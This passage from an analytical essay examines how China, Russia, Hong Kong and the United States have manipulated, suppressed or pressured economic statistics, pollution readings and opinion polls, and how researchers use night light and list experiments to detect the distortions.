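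An average across many autocracies is also weak evidence about any one of them. For China, Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2018), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, used night light to decide how much weight to give various economic indicators, then combined them into an estimate of growth. Contrary to the cross-country average, their results were consistent with growth above the official rate, and they found no sign of the sudden contraction that some observers suspected in late 2015. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' tax-based estimate for an overlapping period. The tax records seem the better guide, because they measure what firms sold and don't depend on a fixed relationship between light and output. However, Liaoning's officials inflated fiscal revenue, so records of public money can also be manipulated.

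Researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by comparing only cities' ranks. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) subtracts a city's rank in reported GDP from its rank in night light. A city that ranks 40th for light and 25th for GDP scores 15, which suggests that it over-reports. Over-reporting appeared lower where social media articles disclosed specific GDP figures, though this association doesn't show that disclosure reduced it. Articles without such figures showed no similar pattern. If every city exaggerates by the same proportion, the ranks don't change and the method can't detect the exaggeration.

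### Pollution readings before and after automation

Comparing reported growth with night light can reveal that local officials exaggerate, but those officials still supply the growth figures. For air pollution, the central government replaced local self-reporting, in stages, with automated monitors that send it readings directly.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the timing of the switch to measure how much officials had been hiding. They compared readings of PM10, airborne particles small enough to inhale, just before and after the switch, a method called a regression discontinuity design. Turning on a new monitor doesn't make a city's air much dirtier, so a sudden jump in the readings that day must come from the way people measure and report pollution. They ran 654 of these comparisons, and because cities switched on different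 days, a single smoggy week or a national policy can't explain the result.

Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed higher. According to the American Economic Association, readings rose in more than 70% of the cities, and the rise was statistically significant in 33. The association takes this as a sign that manipulation was widespread. The average increase was 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, or roughly 30% of the average level after the switch.

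A change of instrument can shift readings even if everyone is honest, but the pattern across cities makes this a poor explanation for the whole jump in reported pollution after monitoring was automated. Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting before automation in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. A machine that reads proportionally higher would also produce bigger jumps in dirty air, but it's harder to see why it would read higher in poor cities. Officials there may have had more reason to hide pollution because cutting it was more costly.

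Residents responded to the new readings by searching online more often for face masks and air filters, and such searches strongly predict purchases. This suggests the false figures had led people to protect themselves too little. It also means many had at least partly believed the old numbers, although they breathed the air every day.

### Tampering with the machines and cleaning the air around them

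Automation ended one kind of cheating, but some officials then tampered with the air entering the monitors. In Xi'an in 2016, an environmental official kept a key to a monitoring station and memorised the password to its computer. He and others repeatedly went in and stuffed cotton gauze into the sampling equipment. The gauze filtered out particles before the machine could measure them, so the readings sent to Beijing were of filtered air and understated the pollution. In 2017 a court sentenced seven people to between 15 and 22 months in prison for damaging a computer system.

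In a larger operation in Linfen, a city in the coal province of Shanxi, people working for the head of the local environmental bureau interfered with six national monitoring stations about a hundred times between April 2017 and March 2018. They blocked the samplers or sprayed them with water. A court convicted 16 people in 2018 and sentenced the bureau chief to two years in prison. These cases prove that tampering happened after monitoring was automated, but we can't infer from them how common it was, because undetected tampering doesn't reach court.

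Tampering now requires people to break into a station and keep quiet about it, which is riskier than changing a number in an office. Cleaning the air near a monitor is safer and often legal. Cities have sent water-spraying trucks to circle monitoring stations. In January 2018, one of these trucks coated the environmental bureau's building in Shizuishan, in north-western China, with ice.

In *Informed Enforcement* (2024), the economists Sebastian Axbard and Zichen Deng used the rules that determined how many air-pollution monitors each Chinese city received to study how monitoring affected enforcement. They found that officials took more action against polluting firms close to a monitor, and that the effect came from officials with stronger career incentives. Monitoring also reduced pollution overall, so the gains were not limited to the air around the monitors. Monitors that officials can't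 easily falsify seem to push them to reduce pollution, though they focus more on firms nearby.

A single reading is therefore weaker evidence about a city's air than it appears. More monitors in more places would help, and so would monitors that local officials don't know about. The US embassy in Beijing published hourly readings from its own monitor from 2008 until March 2025, when the State Department stopped sharing air data from its embassies, citing its budget. China has meanwhile strengthened its own controls. National regulations on environmental monitoring that took effect on 1 January 2026 forbid interfering with monitors and falsifying data. Local officials and monitoring companies can be punished under these rules, but the central government is left to judge its own figures.

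### The youth unemployment rate

That limit matters when a figure embarrasses the central government itself. The National Bureau of Statistics conducts the survey behind China's urban unemployment rate. In June 2023, the rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3%. On 15 August, when the July figure was due, the bureau announced that it would stop publishing unemployment by age group. Its spokesman, Fu Linghui, said that the economy and society were changing and the survey needed improvement. He asked whether students who look for work before graduating should count.

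The rate returned in January 2024 without the students.

| Month | Who counted | Unemployment, ages 16–24 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Students seeking work included | 16.7% |
| June 2023 | Students seeking work included | 21.3% |
| July to November 2023 | No figure published | – |
| December 2023 | Students excluded | 14.9% |
| August 2025 | Students excluded | 18.9% |

The bureau argued that a student's main task is to study, and that the old rate mixed students who wanted a part-time job with young people who had left education and needed to earn a living. Students made up more than 60% of the urban population in that age group, so the distinction mattered.

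A separate rate for people who have left education is useful, but the International Labour Organization's standard definition of unemployment, which most countries follow, includes students who are available for work and looking for it. Excluding them can lower the rate considerably. Suppose 100 young people are working or looking for work, and 21 of them have no job, a rate of 21%. If ten of the 100 are students, six of them jobless, removing the students leaves 15 unemployed out of 90, which lowers the rate to 16.7% without anyone finding a job.

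The drop from 21.3% to 14.9% exaggerates the effect of the new definition, because youth unemployment in China rises in summer, when graduates enter the job market, and falls towards the end of the year. From one December to the next, the rate fell by only 1.8 points. Even that fall reflects both the new definition and any change in young people's chances of finding work. The bureau did not publish both series for a year, which would have separated the two effects.

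Unlike INDEC, the bureau announced the change, explained it and published the new definition beside the new number. It has also published bad news under the new definition, including a rate of 18.9% in August 2025, the highest since the change. The grounds for suspicion are the timing, right after a record high, and the missing months, which outsiders have no comparable survey to fill. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, had estimated that youth unemployment in March 2023 could have been as high as 46.5%, but she counted as unemployed some 16 million young people who were neither studying nor looking for work. Her estimate therefore measures something different and can't show what the bureau would have reported that autumn.

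## State pressure on pollsters in Russia and Hong Kong

Two pollsters with a shared history, the state-owned All-Russian Center for the Study of Public Opinion (VTsIOM, ВЦИОМ in Russian) and the private Levada Center (Левада-Центр), ask Russians much the same questions about President Vladimir Putin. Outsiders can therefore compare two measures of his popularity, whereas they had no comparable survey to use when China's statistics bureau stopped publishing youth unemployment figures.

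### The takeover of VTsIOM

VTsIOM dates from 1987, when Soviet leaders had begun to tolerate opinion research. By the early 2000s, under the sociologist Yuri Levada, it was Russia's best-known pollster. The state owned it, but its researchers decided what to ask and publish. In 2003 the government turned it into a wholly state-owned company. The presidential administration and several ministries have seats on its board, according to Vesti.bg's *Руският държавен социологически център спря да публикува данни за „откритото доверие“*.

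The government presented this as a change of legal form, but a parliamentary election was a few months away, and VTsIOM's polls had shown that many Russians were tired of the war in Chechnya. Levada and nearly all his colleagues left and set up a private pollster, which has carried his name since 2004. Valery Fyodorov, a 29-year-old political consultant, took over VTsIOM.

The researchers took their experience to a new private center, Levada, while the state kept the old center's name. Levada's published table on whether Russia is moving in the right direction begins in July 1996, seven years before the private center existed, because the same people kept asking the same question. Argentina's San Luis price index was similarly useful because it also began before the dispute.

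In September 2016, two weeks before a parliamentary election, Russia's justice ministry declared the pollster Levada a "foreign agent". The law applied this label to organisations that received money from abroad and engaged in political activity, which an amendment that year had expanded to include opinion polling. The ministry cited Levada's foreign funding. Days earlier, Levada had reported a drop in support for the ruling party, United Russia. The timing looked suspicious, but it does not by itself prove that the poll prompted the decision.

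The label made Levada's work riskier but did not close it. Lev Gudkov, then its director, warned that people would not want to talk to a pollster with such a stigma. Levada has to mark what it publishes as the work of a foreign agent, and its release for July 2026 still carries that notice in capital letters. Before the presidential election of March 2018, it stopped publishing polls about the campaign, which left voters without its independent figures when they would have been most useful. It stopped because the law barred foreign agents from taking part in elections and Gudkov feared that the authorities would shut the center down.

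### Two ways to ask about trust

VTsIOM has measured trust in Putin in two ways. In the open question, the interviewer asks which politicians the respondent would trust with important matters of state and suggests no names. In the closed question, the interviewer asks whether the respondent trusts Putin. In one set of wartime results, 32.1% of respondents named Putin in the open question and 77.5% said they trusted him in the closed one, according to 24 Канал's *Подают Путину сигнал*.

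The lower figure comes from an open question, which also measures whether a name comes to mind. A person may trust the president and still name nobody, or may think of "politicians" as the people below him. The sociologist Igor Eidman told 24 Канал that some respondents may not guess that they are supposed to write Putin's name. Some news outlets therefore go too far in treating the lower figure as the true one. Charter 97's *В России прекратили публиковать реальный рейтинг Путина после падения ниже 30%* (2026) calls it Putin's "real" rating in its headline.

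The closed question has the opposite weakness, because a respondent who distrusts Putin has to tell a stranger so, in a country at war that punishes dissent. With the open question, she can leave him out. Shulga (2026) argues in *There’s a Better Way To Measure How Much Russians Support Putin* that the closed question measures only how well Russians can work out the acceptable answer. But if it measured only that, the result should hardly have changed while the acceptable answer stayed the same, and in 2026 it fell. Shulga himself considers the decline important.

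At the beginning of April, 73.8% of respondents said they trusted Putin when asked about him directly, while 29.5% named him unprompted in the latest poll with an open question. The 44-point gap includes people who forgot him, people who support him without enthusiasm, and people who were afraid to say they didn't trust him. Neither question can show how many belong to each group, so researchers have tried to find out with list experiments.

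Each question can still track change if the pollster keeps asking it in the same way. In May 2019 Putin's rating on VTsIOM's open question fell to 31.7%, the lowest since 2006. His spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, publicly asked the experts to explain how this fitted with the president's high electoral ratings. The next day VTsIOM published his rating on a closed question, which was 72.3%.

The trust figure more than doubled in a week because VTsIOM had asked a different question, and many headlines gave the new number. Anyone who knew about the change could allow for it, and VTsIOM also kept asking the open question, so the damage to the data was limited. There is a record of Peskov's request, but none of an order to change the question. Eidman claims that VTsIOM once withdrew the open question after a rebuke from the presidential administration, but he gives no date or evidence.

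### Putin's ratings in 2026

Between late December 2025 and late April 2026, Putin's approval in VTsIOM's weekly telephone poll fell by 12.2 percentage points to 65.6%, the lowest since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Zadorozhnyy's *After Putin approval rating hits wartime low, Russia's state pollster revises methodology*. Commentators linked the fall to a weakening economy, internet shutdowns and restrictions on the messaging app Telegram.

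VTsIOM normally publishes its weekly rating of Vladimir Putin at ten on Friday morning. The rating came two hours late on 24 April and did not appear on 1 May, as Радио Свобода's *ВЦИОМ не опубликовал еженедельный рейтинг Владимира Путина* reported. VTsIOM blamed the May holidays for the gap, which lasted two weeks, although in 2025 it had published on 9 May, also a public holiday.

The ratings returned on 15 May with a new method. VTsIOM now interviews 1,600 people a week, half by phone and half at home. Approval rose to 66.8%, its first increase since December.

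VTsIOM's Mikhail Mamonov had given the reasons at a round table the day before, according to Kommersant's *Поквартирники против телефонников*. He said phone polls were missing older people, who fear telephone fraud, while door-to-door polls miss the young and the middle class. Connections had also got worse, and new rules on labelling business calls had made phone polling harder. VTsIOM's *Не только CATI* (computer-assisted telephone interviewing) also presents combining phone and door-to-door polls as normal international practice.

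Pollsters in many countries do struggle to get people to answer the phone, and older Russians who hang up on strangers may well think differently of Putin from those who stay on the line. But interviewing people at home also changes what they are willing to say, as other pollsters at the round table admitted. Viktor Poturemsky of the research firm INSOMAR said it is harder to tell someone to their face that you won't vote for their party. Larisa Pautova of the Public Opinion Foundation (FOM), which interviews people at home and also works with the Kremlin, agreed that her method gives United Russia higher ratings.

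The party ratings allow a rough check. The third column below shows the results the home half of the new sample would have needed to give to produce the published average if the phone half had answered exactly as phone respondents did in April.

| Party | Phone only, April | Combined, early May | Implied result at home | FOM's result at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Russia | 27.7% | 31.2% | 34.7% | 39% |
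| New People | 13.4% | 9.1% | 4.8% | 6% |

The implied figures lie in the direction of FOM's, so the new method could explain the whole shift even if no one changed their mind. United Russia gained 3.5 points with the new method at the start of a parliamentary election campaign.

The evidence that the new method raised the figure is weaker for Putin's approval. The increase was 1.2 points, within VTsIOM's stated margin of error of 2.5. FOM, which announced no change of method, also reported a rise in positive assessments of Putin at about that time, from 73% to 75%, according to Радіо Свобода's *Росія*. The decline in his approval may really have paused.

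The decline may also have continued, hidden by the average. If the people VTsIOM interviewed at home gave Putin 71%, the share FOM found a week later, then the half interviewed by phone must have given him 62.6% for the average to be 66.8%. That would have been another fall of three points. This is only an illustration, because FOM words its question differently. Separate weekly results for the two halves would show whether the decline continued, but the combined figure alone doesn't show whether opinion changed between April and May.

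Meanwhile VTsIOM had stopped publishing the open rating. It had published the rating monthly until 5 April, when it gave 29.5% for March, down 5.5 points since the start of the year and 19.5 points since March 2024. In 2014 the rating had been 68%. By 8 June VTsIOM had published neither the April nor the May figure, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian pollster stops publishing Putin's 'open trust' figures as ratings slide*, though it still published the much higher closed rating every week.

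| Survey week | Method | Approve of Putin's work | Trust Putin (closed question) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | Phone | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 4–10 May | Phone and home | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| 11–17 May | Phone and home | 69.4% | 73.8% |
| Late May | Phone and home | 66.6% | 72.3% |
| 15–21 June | Phone and home | 70.4% | 76.7% |
| 22–28 June | Phone and home | 66.9% | 73.3% |
| 14–20 September | Phone and home | 68.0% | 73.6% |
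| 23–29 November | Phone and home | 71.0% | 76.5% |

The Moscow Times' *Putin’s Job Approval Rating Sees Sharpest Weekly Drop Since Ukraine Invasion* (2026) reported that the drop in late June was the sharpest in a single week since the 2022 invasion. It coincided with a fuel shortage. But the drop was 3.5 points, and chance alone can produce a difference of about 3.2 points between two random samples of 1,600 people. It also followed a rise of nearly four points and returned approval to its level at the end of May. The winter decline, which lasted many consecutive weeks, is much better evidence of a change in opinion. By late November, according to TASS's *Putin’s public trust rating exceeds 76%*, approval had recovered to 71%, still well below the 77.8% of the previous December.

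### Bad news from a state pollster

VTsIOM reported most of this decline itself, week after week, which a pollster that simply did what the Kremlin wanted would be unlikely to do. But Eidman believes Kremlin officials around Sergei Kiriyenko, a deputy head of the presidential administration, had the low figures "drawn" to signal to Putin that he should freeze the war.

That's hard to reconcile with other pollsters' results. FOM recorded a three-point fall in a single week around the end of April. Levada, which Kiriyenko's people do not run, reported that its rating for Putin had been falling for six months. The simplest explanation is that Putin really had become less popular and VTsIOM's interviewers recorded it. A government also has reasons to want honest polls, since it needs to know when people are getting angry, and publishing some bad news makes the good news more believable.

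In late April, the independent pollster Levada put the president's approval rating at 79%, while the state pollster VTsIOM put it at about 65.6%. This is strong evidence against the idea that VTsIOM inflates the figure compared with what an independent pollster would find. It doesn't show that VTsIOM was understating his support, because the two used different methods (Levada traditionally interviews people at home). Nor does it show whether Russians answer either pollster truthfully.

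The two also agree fairly well about timing. Левада-Центр's *Рейтинги мая 2026 года* (2026) describes a decline that lasted more than half a year and stopped in May, the month VTsIOM changed its sample. The share of Russians who thought the country was going in the right direction rose that month from 55% to 61%. It then fell to 52% in June and recovered slightly to 54% in July, according to Левада-Центр's *Рейтинги июля 2026 года* (2026). This supports both VTsIOM's May increase and its weak result at the end of June. Levada also kept publishing the results of its own open question, in which Putin still came first in July.

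The disappearance of VTsIOM's open rating looks worse than the change of sample. VTsIOM announced the new sample, gave reasons for it and published some disappointing results with it. The open rating just stopped appearing after a record wartime low. A pollster can mislead the public without falsifying anything by publishing only the more flattering of two honest measurements.

Denis Volkov, Levada's director, told Ведомости (*Социологи объяснили расхождение рейтингов партий*, 2026) that interviews at home are the better guide because they come closer to election results. That would be a strong argument in a country with free elections, and Hungary's 2026 election tested rival pollsters in this way. A close match with the official result is less reassuring in Russia, where the authorities also control who may stand and who counts the votes.

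Russians seem to be losing faith in polls. In November 2026 VTsIOM reported that trust in poll results had fallen for the third year in a row, according to Коммерсантъ's *Опрос имеет значение* (2026). VTsIOM measured this with a poll, and people who distrust polls are probably less likely to answer one, so the true level of trust may be lower than it reported.

### The raid on Hong Kong's Public Opinion Research Institute

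On 13 January 2025, police in Hong Kong raided the office of the Public Opinion Research Institute (PORI) and took its president, Robert Chung, and two other staff members to a police station to help with a national security investigation. PORI began in 1991 as a programme of the University of Hong Kong and became independent in 2019. It regularly asked residents about the city's leader, government policies and the police, and whether they saw themselves as Hongkongers or Chinese.

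After Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020, dozens of civil society groups disbanded and large protests stopped. PORI's polls were among the few remaining signs of public opinion, as Leung (2025) reported for Hong Kong Free Press. One poll in November 2024 found that more residents than ever believed the news media were censoring themselves.

The authorities denied that the raid had anything to do with polling. Weeks earlier, police had issued an arrest warrant and a bounty of HK$1 million for Chung Kim-wah, a former deputy head of PORI who had moved to Britain in 2022. They accused him of inciting secession and colluding with a foreign country. The security secretary, Chris Tang, said the case against Chung was unrelated to PORI's surveys. But newspapers backed by Beijing criticised the polling itself. Ta Kung Pao quoted an unnamed scholar who accused the institute of manipulating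 its samples and "deceiving and alarming the public".

PORI had already begun to drop sensitive questions well before the raid:

- In July 2020, police searched its office the day before an unofficial opposition primary that it was helping to organise.
- In June 2023, it cancelled the release of a survey on the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, after "suggestions" from government departments. It also cut about a quarter of its regular questions, including ones about ethnic identity and the police.
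- In July 2023, it stopped publishing results on some topics and kept them for academic research, internal use or paying customers.
- In July 2024, it suspended its surveys on Tiananmen, the anniversary of the 1997 handover to China and the popularity of the city's Executive Councillors, because nobody was downloading the data.

Robert Chung said some of these cuts were meant to save resources and reduce the effort spent on questions that nobody reported or used, and that might cause political disputes. This may be partly true, but the dropped questions were largely the ones most likely to annoy Beijing, and low demand for a survey isn't surprising once its results are no longer public.

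In February 2025, a month after the raid, PORI announced that it would suspend all its self-funded research, including surveys it had repeated since the early 1990s, and that it might close. The suspension left a gap in the public record of how opinion in Hong Kong changed after that winter, even if Tang is right that the investigation concerned one man abroad.

A missing survey is harder to correct than a false number. Argentine households could add ten points to the official inflation rate because other people were still measuring prices. But pollsters can't find out in 2030 what people thought in March 2025, because people remember their past opinions badly and may by then have new reasons to hide them.

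### Donald Trump's lawsuit against Ann Selzer

In the United States, a civil lawsuit put pressure on a pollster. A few days before the 2024 presidential election, the Des Moines Register published a poll by J. Ann Selzer in which Kamala Harris led Donald Trump in Iowa by 47% to 44%. Trump won the state by 13 points. In December 2024, as president-elect, he sued Selzer, her company, the newspaper and its owner, Gannett. Two Iowa Republicans joined his lawsuit.

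The plaintiffs alleged consumer fraud, fraudulent misrepresentation and negligent misrepresentation, and asked the court to stop the defendants from publishing further deceptive polls. They said the poll had damaged their reputations and made them spend time and campaign money, according to CBS News' *Judge dismisses Trump's 2024 lawsuit against Des Moines Register over poll results*. Selzer argued that she had used the same method that earned her a reputation for accuracy. Iowa Public Radio's *Judge dismisses Trump lawsuit over 'Des Moines Register' 2024 presidential poll* (2026) reported that she calls the result a "spectacular miss". She has since left political polling, a decision she says she made before the election.

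Her poll missed the election margin between the candidates by 16 points. She had interviewed 808 likely voters, and with a sample that size, chance should rarely move the margin by more than about seven points. So her method must have been biased too, perhaps because Trump's supporters answered less often or because she misjudged who would vote. An error that large needs explaining, but it isn't evidence of fraud.

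Judge Scott Beattie dismissed the case on 23 September 2026. He ruled that the First Amendment protects election polls as political speech, and that a poll is an estimate, which does not become a false statement of fact because the election turns out differently. He found that the claims would fail even if Selzer had fabricated the results, as the plaintiffs alleged. He also refused to ban future polls and dismissed the case "with prejudice", so the plaintiffs can't file the same claims again, according to TheWrap's *Trump’s ‘Election Interference’ Lawsuit Against Des Moines Register Tossed by Iowa Judge*. A spokesperson for Trump's lawyers called the poll a "scam" and told The Daily Beast that the ruling would be appealed to the Iowa Supreme Court (*Trump Suffers Stinging Defeat in Battle Against Pollster*).

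The ruling gives American pollsters strong protection, including dishonest ones. A pollster who invented numbers would have more to fear from damage to her reputation than from a lawsuit of this kind. That seems an acceptable drawback, because every pollster is sometimes wrong, and the alternative is to let politicians sue whenever that happens.

Even a failed lawsuit can burden a pollster. Selzer spent almost two years as a defendant, and avoided legal fees only because the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation, represented her for free. Belin (2026), in *Why Trump's lawsuit against Selzer, Des Moines Register failed on every level*, points out that other companies Trump has sued have preferred to settle. A small pollster who gets a surprising result in the next campaign may decide not to publish it. Accuracy would not necessarily protect her. The Daily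 Beast reports that in January 2026 Trump announced a lawsuit over a New York Times poll that had shown him and Harris tied at 48% nationally, which was close to the final result, a 1.5-point win for Trump in the popular vote.

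## Whether people answer truthfully: list experiments in China and Russia

Comparing Levada's polls with VTsIOM's can't show how many Russians hide their views from both. To estimate that, researchers have mostly used list experiments.

### How a list experiment works

Researchers divide their respondents at random into two groups. The control group gets four harmless statements, about food or sport for example, and each person reports how many she agrees with, but not which ones. The treatment group gets the same four and a fifth, "I support the president". Suppose the control group agrees with 2.10 statements on average and the treatment group with 2.75. Because chance decided who went into which group, both should agree with about the same number of harmless statements, so the difference comes from the fifth:

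estimated support = 2.75 − 2.10 = 0.65, or 65%

If 80% say they support the president when an interviewer asks them outright, the estimate of preference falsification is 15 percentage points.

Answering "three" doesn't reveal what a person thinks of the president, but answering "none" in the treatment group does, so researchers try to include other statements that most people accept.

People's varied opinions about the harmless statements make the estimate imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 (a measure of how widely individual counts spread around the average), the margin of error is:

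1.96 × √(1/1000 + 1/1000) ≈ 0.09

True support could therefore be anywhere from about 56% to 74%. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have a margin of error of about 2 points, and a list experiment would need about 35,000 people to match that. *Assessing the validity of prevalence estimates in double list experiments* cites a meta-analysis which found that typical list experiments are too small to detect the misreporting they are designed to measure.

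The subtraction also works only if people count the sensitive statement honestly and its presence doesn't change how they count the others. The second condition didn't hold in Russia.

### Support for the government in China

Surveys that question Chinese citizens directly find high support for the government. In *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, Truex (2025) knows of no exception. Truex also discusses list experiments, including one by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, who surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and a similar number that November. They used quotas to match the sample to the census on age, gender, income and province.

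When asked directly, about 95% of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership. Support was 65–70% when measured with a list experiment, which put the statement about Xi alongside harmless ones saying that the respondent eats out every day, thinks frugality is a virtue and loves being close to nature. Agreement that the government works for the people was over 90% when asked directly and about 65% in the list experiment. Agreement that China's system of government is better than any other the respondent can think of was 85–89% when asked directly and just over 50% in the list experiment.

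Their result on protest is less convincing. In the list experiment, nearly 40% agreed that they would not protest because they were afraid. When asked directly, only 8% of those who said they would not protest gave fear as the reason. Some of this difference may arise because the direct question made people choose between fear and support for government policy, while the lists presented the two reasons separately, so people could agree with both.

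Other researchers have found gaps of very different sizes:

| Study | Survey | What it asked about | Direct answer minus list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | Face to face, 2012–13 | Trust in central government | 4 points |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online, 2018 | Trust in central government | 14 points |
| Robinson and Tannenberg | Online | Four common measures of regime support | 16–22 points |
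| Li, Shi and Zhu | Online | Trust in national leaders | 28 points |
| Carter, Carter and Schick | Online, 2020 | Xi, the government and the political system | 25–28 points on average |

*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* takes its figure for Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) from their working paper for V-Dem, an institute that studies democracy. Truex gives their estimate as 24.5–26.5 points, so even one team's estimates have changed.

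Wenfang Tang's survey found a small gap, with 92% trusting the central government when asked directly and 88% by list. His sample is the best in the table because it is nationally representative. But Carter and her co-authors argue that his list protected people poorly, because an official could check some of its statements and because interviewers have seen respondents count on their fingers. If so, people may have hidden their views in the list experiment too. Online surveys, by contrast, may exaggerate how much the whole population conceals. Their samples tend to be young, urban and educated, and Robinson and Tannenberg found self-censorship most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents.

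*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2023) surveyed 1,602 people soon after China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018. Trust in the central government was 90.4% when asked directly and 76.7% by list, but the interval around the list estimate runs from 56% to 97%, so this comparison alone doesn't show that anyone overstated their trust. The evidence of overstatement is stronger for the term limit. Excluding people who chose a neutral answer, 59.6% openly supported its removal, against 37.0% by list, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Even when asked directly, about 40% of this group didn't support a decision that let Xi stay in power, so many respondents don't give the loyal answer to every political question.

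### Putin's popularity and the Castro test

*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) reports list experiments added to Levada's national surveys in January and March 2015, each of which reached about 1,600 people. Respondents saw a list of politicians and reported only how many they supported. The control group's list had the leaders of three parties that the Kremlin tolerated, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, and the treatment group's list also included Putin. In January the control group averaged 1.11 and the treatment group 1.92. The difference puts Putin's support at 81%, compared with 86% when respondents were asked directly. Using a list of past leaders (Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin) instead gave 79%. Frye and his colleagues concluded that most of Putin's popularity was genuine.

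Many Russians support no politician at all, so an opponent of Putin who answered honestly would often have to say "none", which would reveal that she did not support him. PONARS Eurasia's memo *Is Putin's popularity real?* calculates the worst case. If everyone in the treatment group who claimed to support exactly one politician really supported nobody, Putin's support would drop to between 44% and 47%. The memo calls this implausible, since it requires that not one respondent supported Putin alone.

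Frye and his co-authors also tested the method on someone Russians had no reason to lie about. This placebo list named foreign leaders, with Fidel Castro replacing Putin as the extra name. Castro's support was 60% when people were asked directly but 51% when estimated from the list. Fear could hardly explain the gap, so the list itself must have lowered the estimate. They call this artificial deflation. A second placebo list, about personal characteristics, correctly found that about 28% of respondents were over 55, so the problem may be specific to lists of politicians. Perhaps a prominent name makes the others look worse, and people stop counting someone they would otherwise have included.

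When the team repeated the work between 2020 and 2022, Putin's gap had grown, and so had the gaps for harmless figures. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, report these results, among others:

| Figure | Date | Direct question | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | March 2021 | 63% | 40% or 44%, depending on the list |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Putin | June 2021 | 69% | 46% or 48% |
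| Leonid Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Pavel Grudinin, a Communist presidential candidate | June 2021 | 30% | 18% |
| Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 63% |
| Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 40% |

Without the placebos, the 2021 figures would have suggested that Putin had lost his majority and that fear was hiding it. If a harmless figure's gap measures the error of the method, subtracting it from Putin's gap leaves the part due to fear. In June 2021 Putin's gap was 21 or 23 points and Brezhnev's was 22, which leaves about zero. In June 2022 Putin's was 21 and Castro's was 14, which leaves 7. But that month the team also tried lists made of statements about the respondent, such as being satisfied with one's income, and these gave gaps of 29 for Putin and 31 for Castro, which leaves −2. Each of these differences has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, so the experiments could miss falsification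 of ten points.

Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they don't claim to have settled the question. Anyone who disagrees would have to believe that Russians were also hiding a dislike of Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin.

In early 2021, soon after the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was arrested, 20–22% of respondents openly supported him, and list experiments put his support at 15–23%. If lists undercount support for every politician, his real support was higher than either figure, and people were concealing it. The correction that restores Putin's rating therefore also suggests that some Russians were afraid to answer honestly about Navalny.

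### Other errors, and the Chinese results again

A longer list can also raise estimates. *Placebo Statements in List Experiments* (Ostwald and Riambau, 2019) found that people with little education gave higher counts in face-to-face interviews in Singapore simply because the list was longer. The paper recommends adding a statement to the control list that cannot be true of anyone, so that both groups see lists of the same length.

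Careless answers cause a different error. Someone who picks a number at random averages 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2.0 on a list of four. The difference is 0.5, so random answers pull the estimate towards 50%. If 95% of careful respondents supported a leader and half the sample answered at random, the estimate would be about 73%. Random answers can't explain all of the Russian results, since Grudinin's estimate moved away from 50%. Adding a statement that is never true to the shorter list makes the lists equal in length, but random answers then average the same in both groups and pull the estimate towards zero. Agerberg and Tannenberg (2021), in *Dealing with measurement error in list experiments*, warn that inattentive respondents can bias the results severely.

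Carter, Carter and Schick checked for careless answers by asking directly about hiking, travel and city life, and later putting the same topics in a list. About half the respondents gave a count that didn't match their earlier answers. Removing them left the main results much the same, which is good evidence that carelessness doesn't explain the whole gap. However, a person guessing at random would still pass the check about one time in four.

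Their published checks do not include a harmless political figure like Castro. They call their list estimates an upper bound on support for the Communist Party, because some people may fear online surveillance too much to answer even a list honestly, but this holds only if fear is the sole source of error. Nobody knows whether Chinese respondents undercount the items that apply to them, as Russians did in 2021 and 2022. If they do, true support is higher than the lists show. The Russian experiments used interviewers with tablets, and Frye and his co-authors cite an online list experiment about Putin in which the error went the other way.

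A much larger Chinese experiment avoids the problems of online samples, but its estimate is hard to compare with answers to direct questions. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) analysed face-to-face interviews conducted with 12,156 people in 2015. The control group counted how many of four professions they trusted (doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers), and the treatment group's list also included county or district officials. The list experiment estimated that 23.4% trusted the officials, with a margin of 5 points. In a separate 2014 survey that used a direct question, 37.8% rated them at least 6 out of 10 for trustworthiness. A different cutoff would change the 37.8%, and Li and colleagues caution against comparing levels of trust across surveys.

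When asked directly, people with health insurance or a pension said they trusted local officials more than people without these benefits did, which fits a popular theory that the government earns support by providing welfare. That link disappeared in the list experiment. Falsified answers may therefore have misled researchers about why people support the government, as well as how much they support it.

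Nicholson and Huang's list experiment put trust in local government at 67%, nearly three times the figure that Li and colleagues found for county officials. The samples and wording differ, but list estimates that far apart can't establish exact levels. Direct answers above 90% probably overstate support for the central government, since four of the five studies in the table found double-digit gaps. Still, every estimate of trust in the central government or support for Xi shows a majority. Truex similarly concludes that support is broad but "almost certainly" inflated. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) interprets the literature on autocracies as showing less falsification than many people assume, which fits Russia better than China. It also notes that direct questions sometimes outperform lists.

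### Support for the war in Ukraine

Early in the full-scale war, Chapkovski and Schaub ran a list experiment with an online sample of 3,000 Russians. One item on the list was the actions of the Russian armed forces. LSE's *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (2022) gives the other three as monthly payments to poor families, legalising same-sex marriage, and state measures to prevent abortion. When asked directly, 71% said they supported the armed forces' actions, while the list experiment estimated support at 61%.

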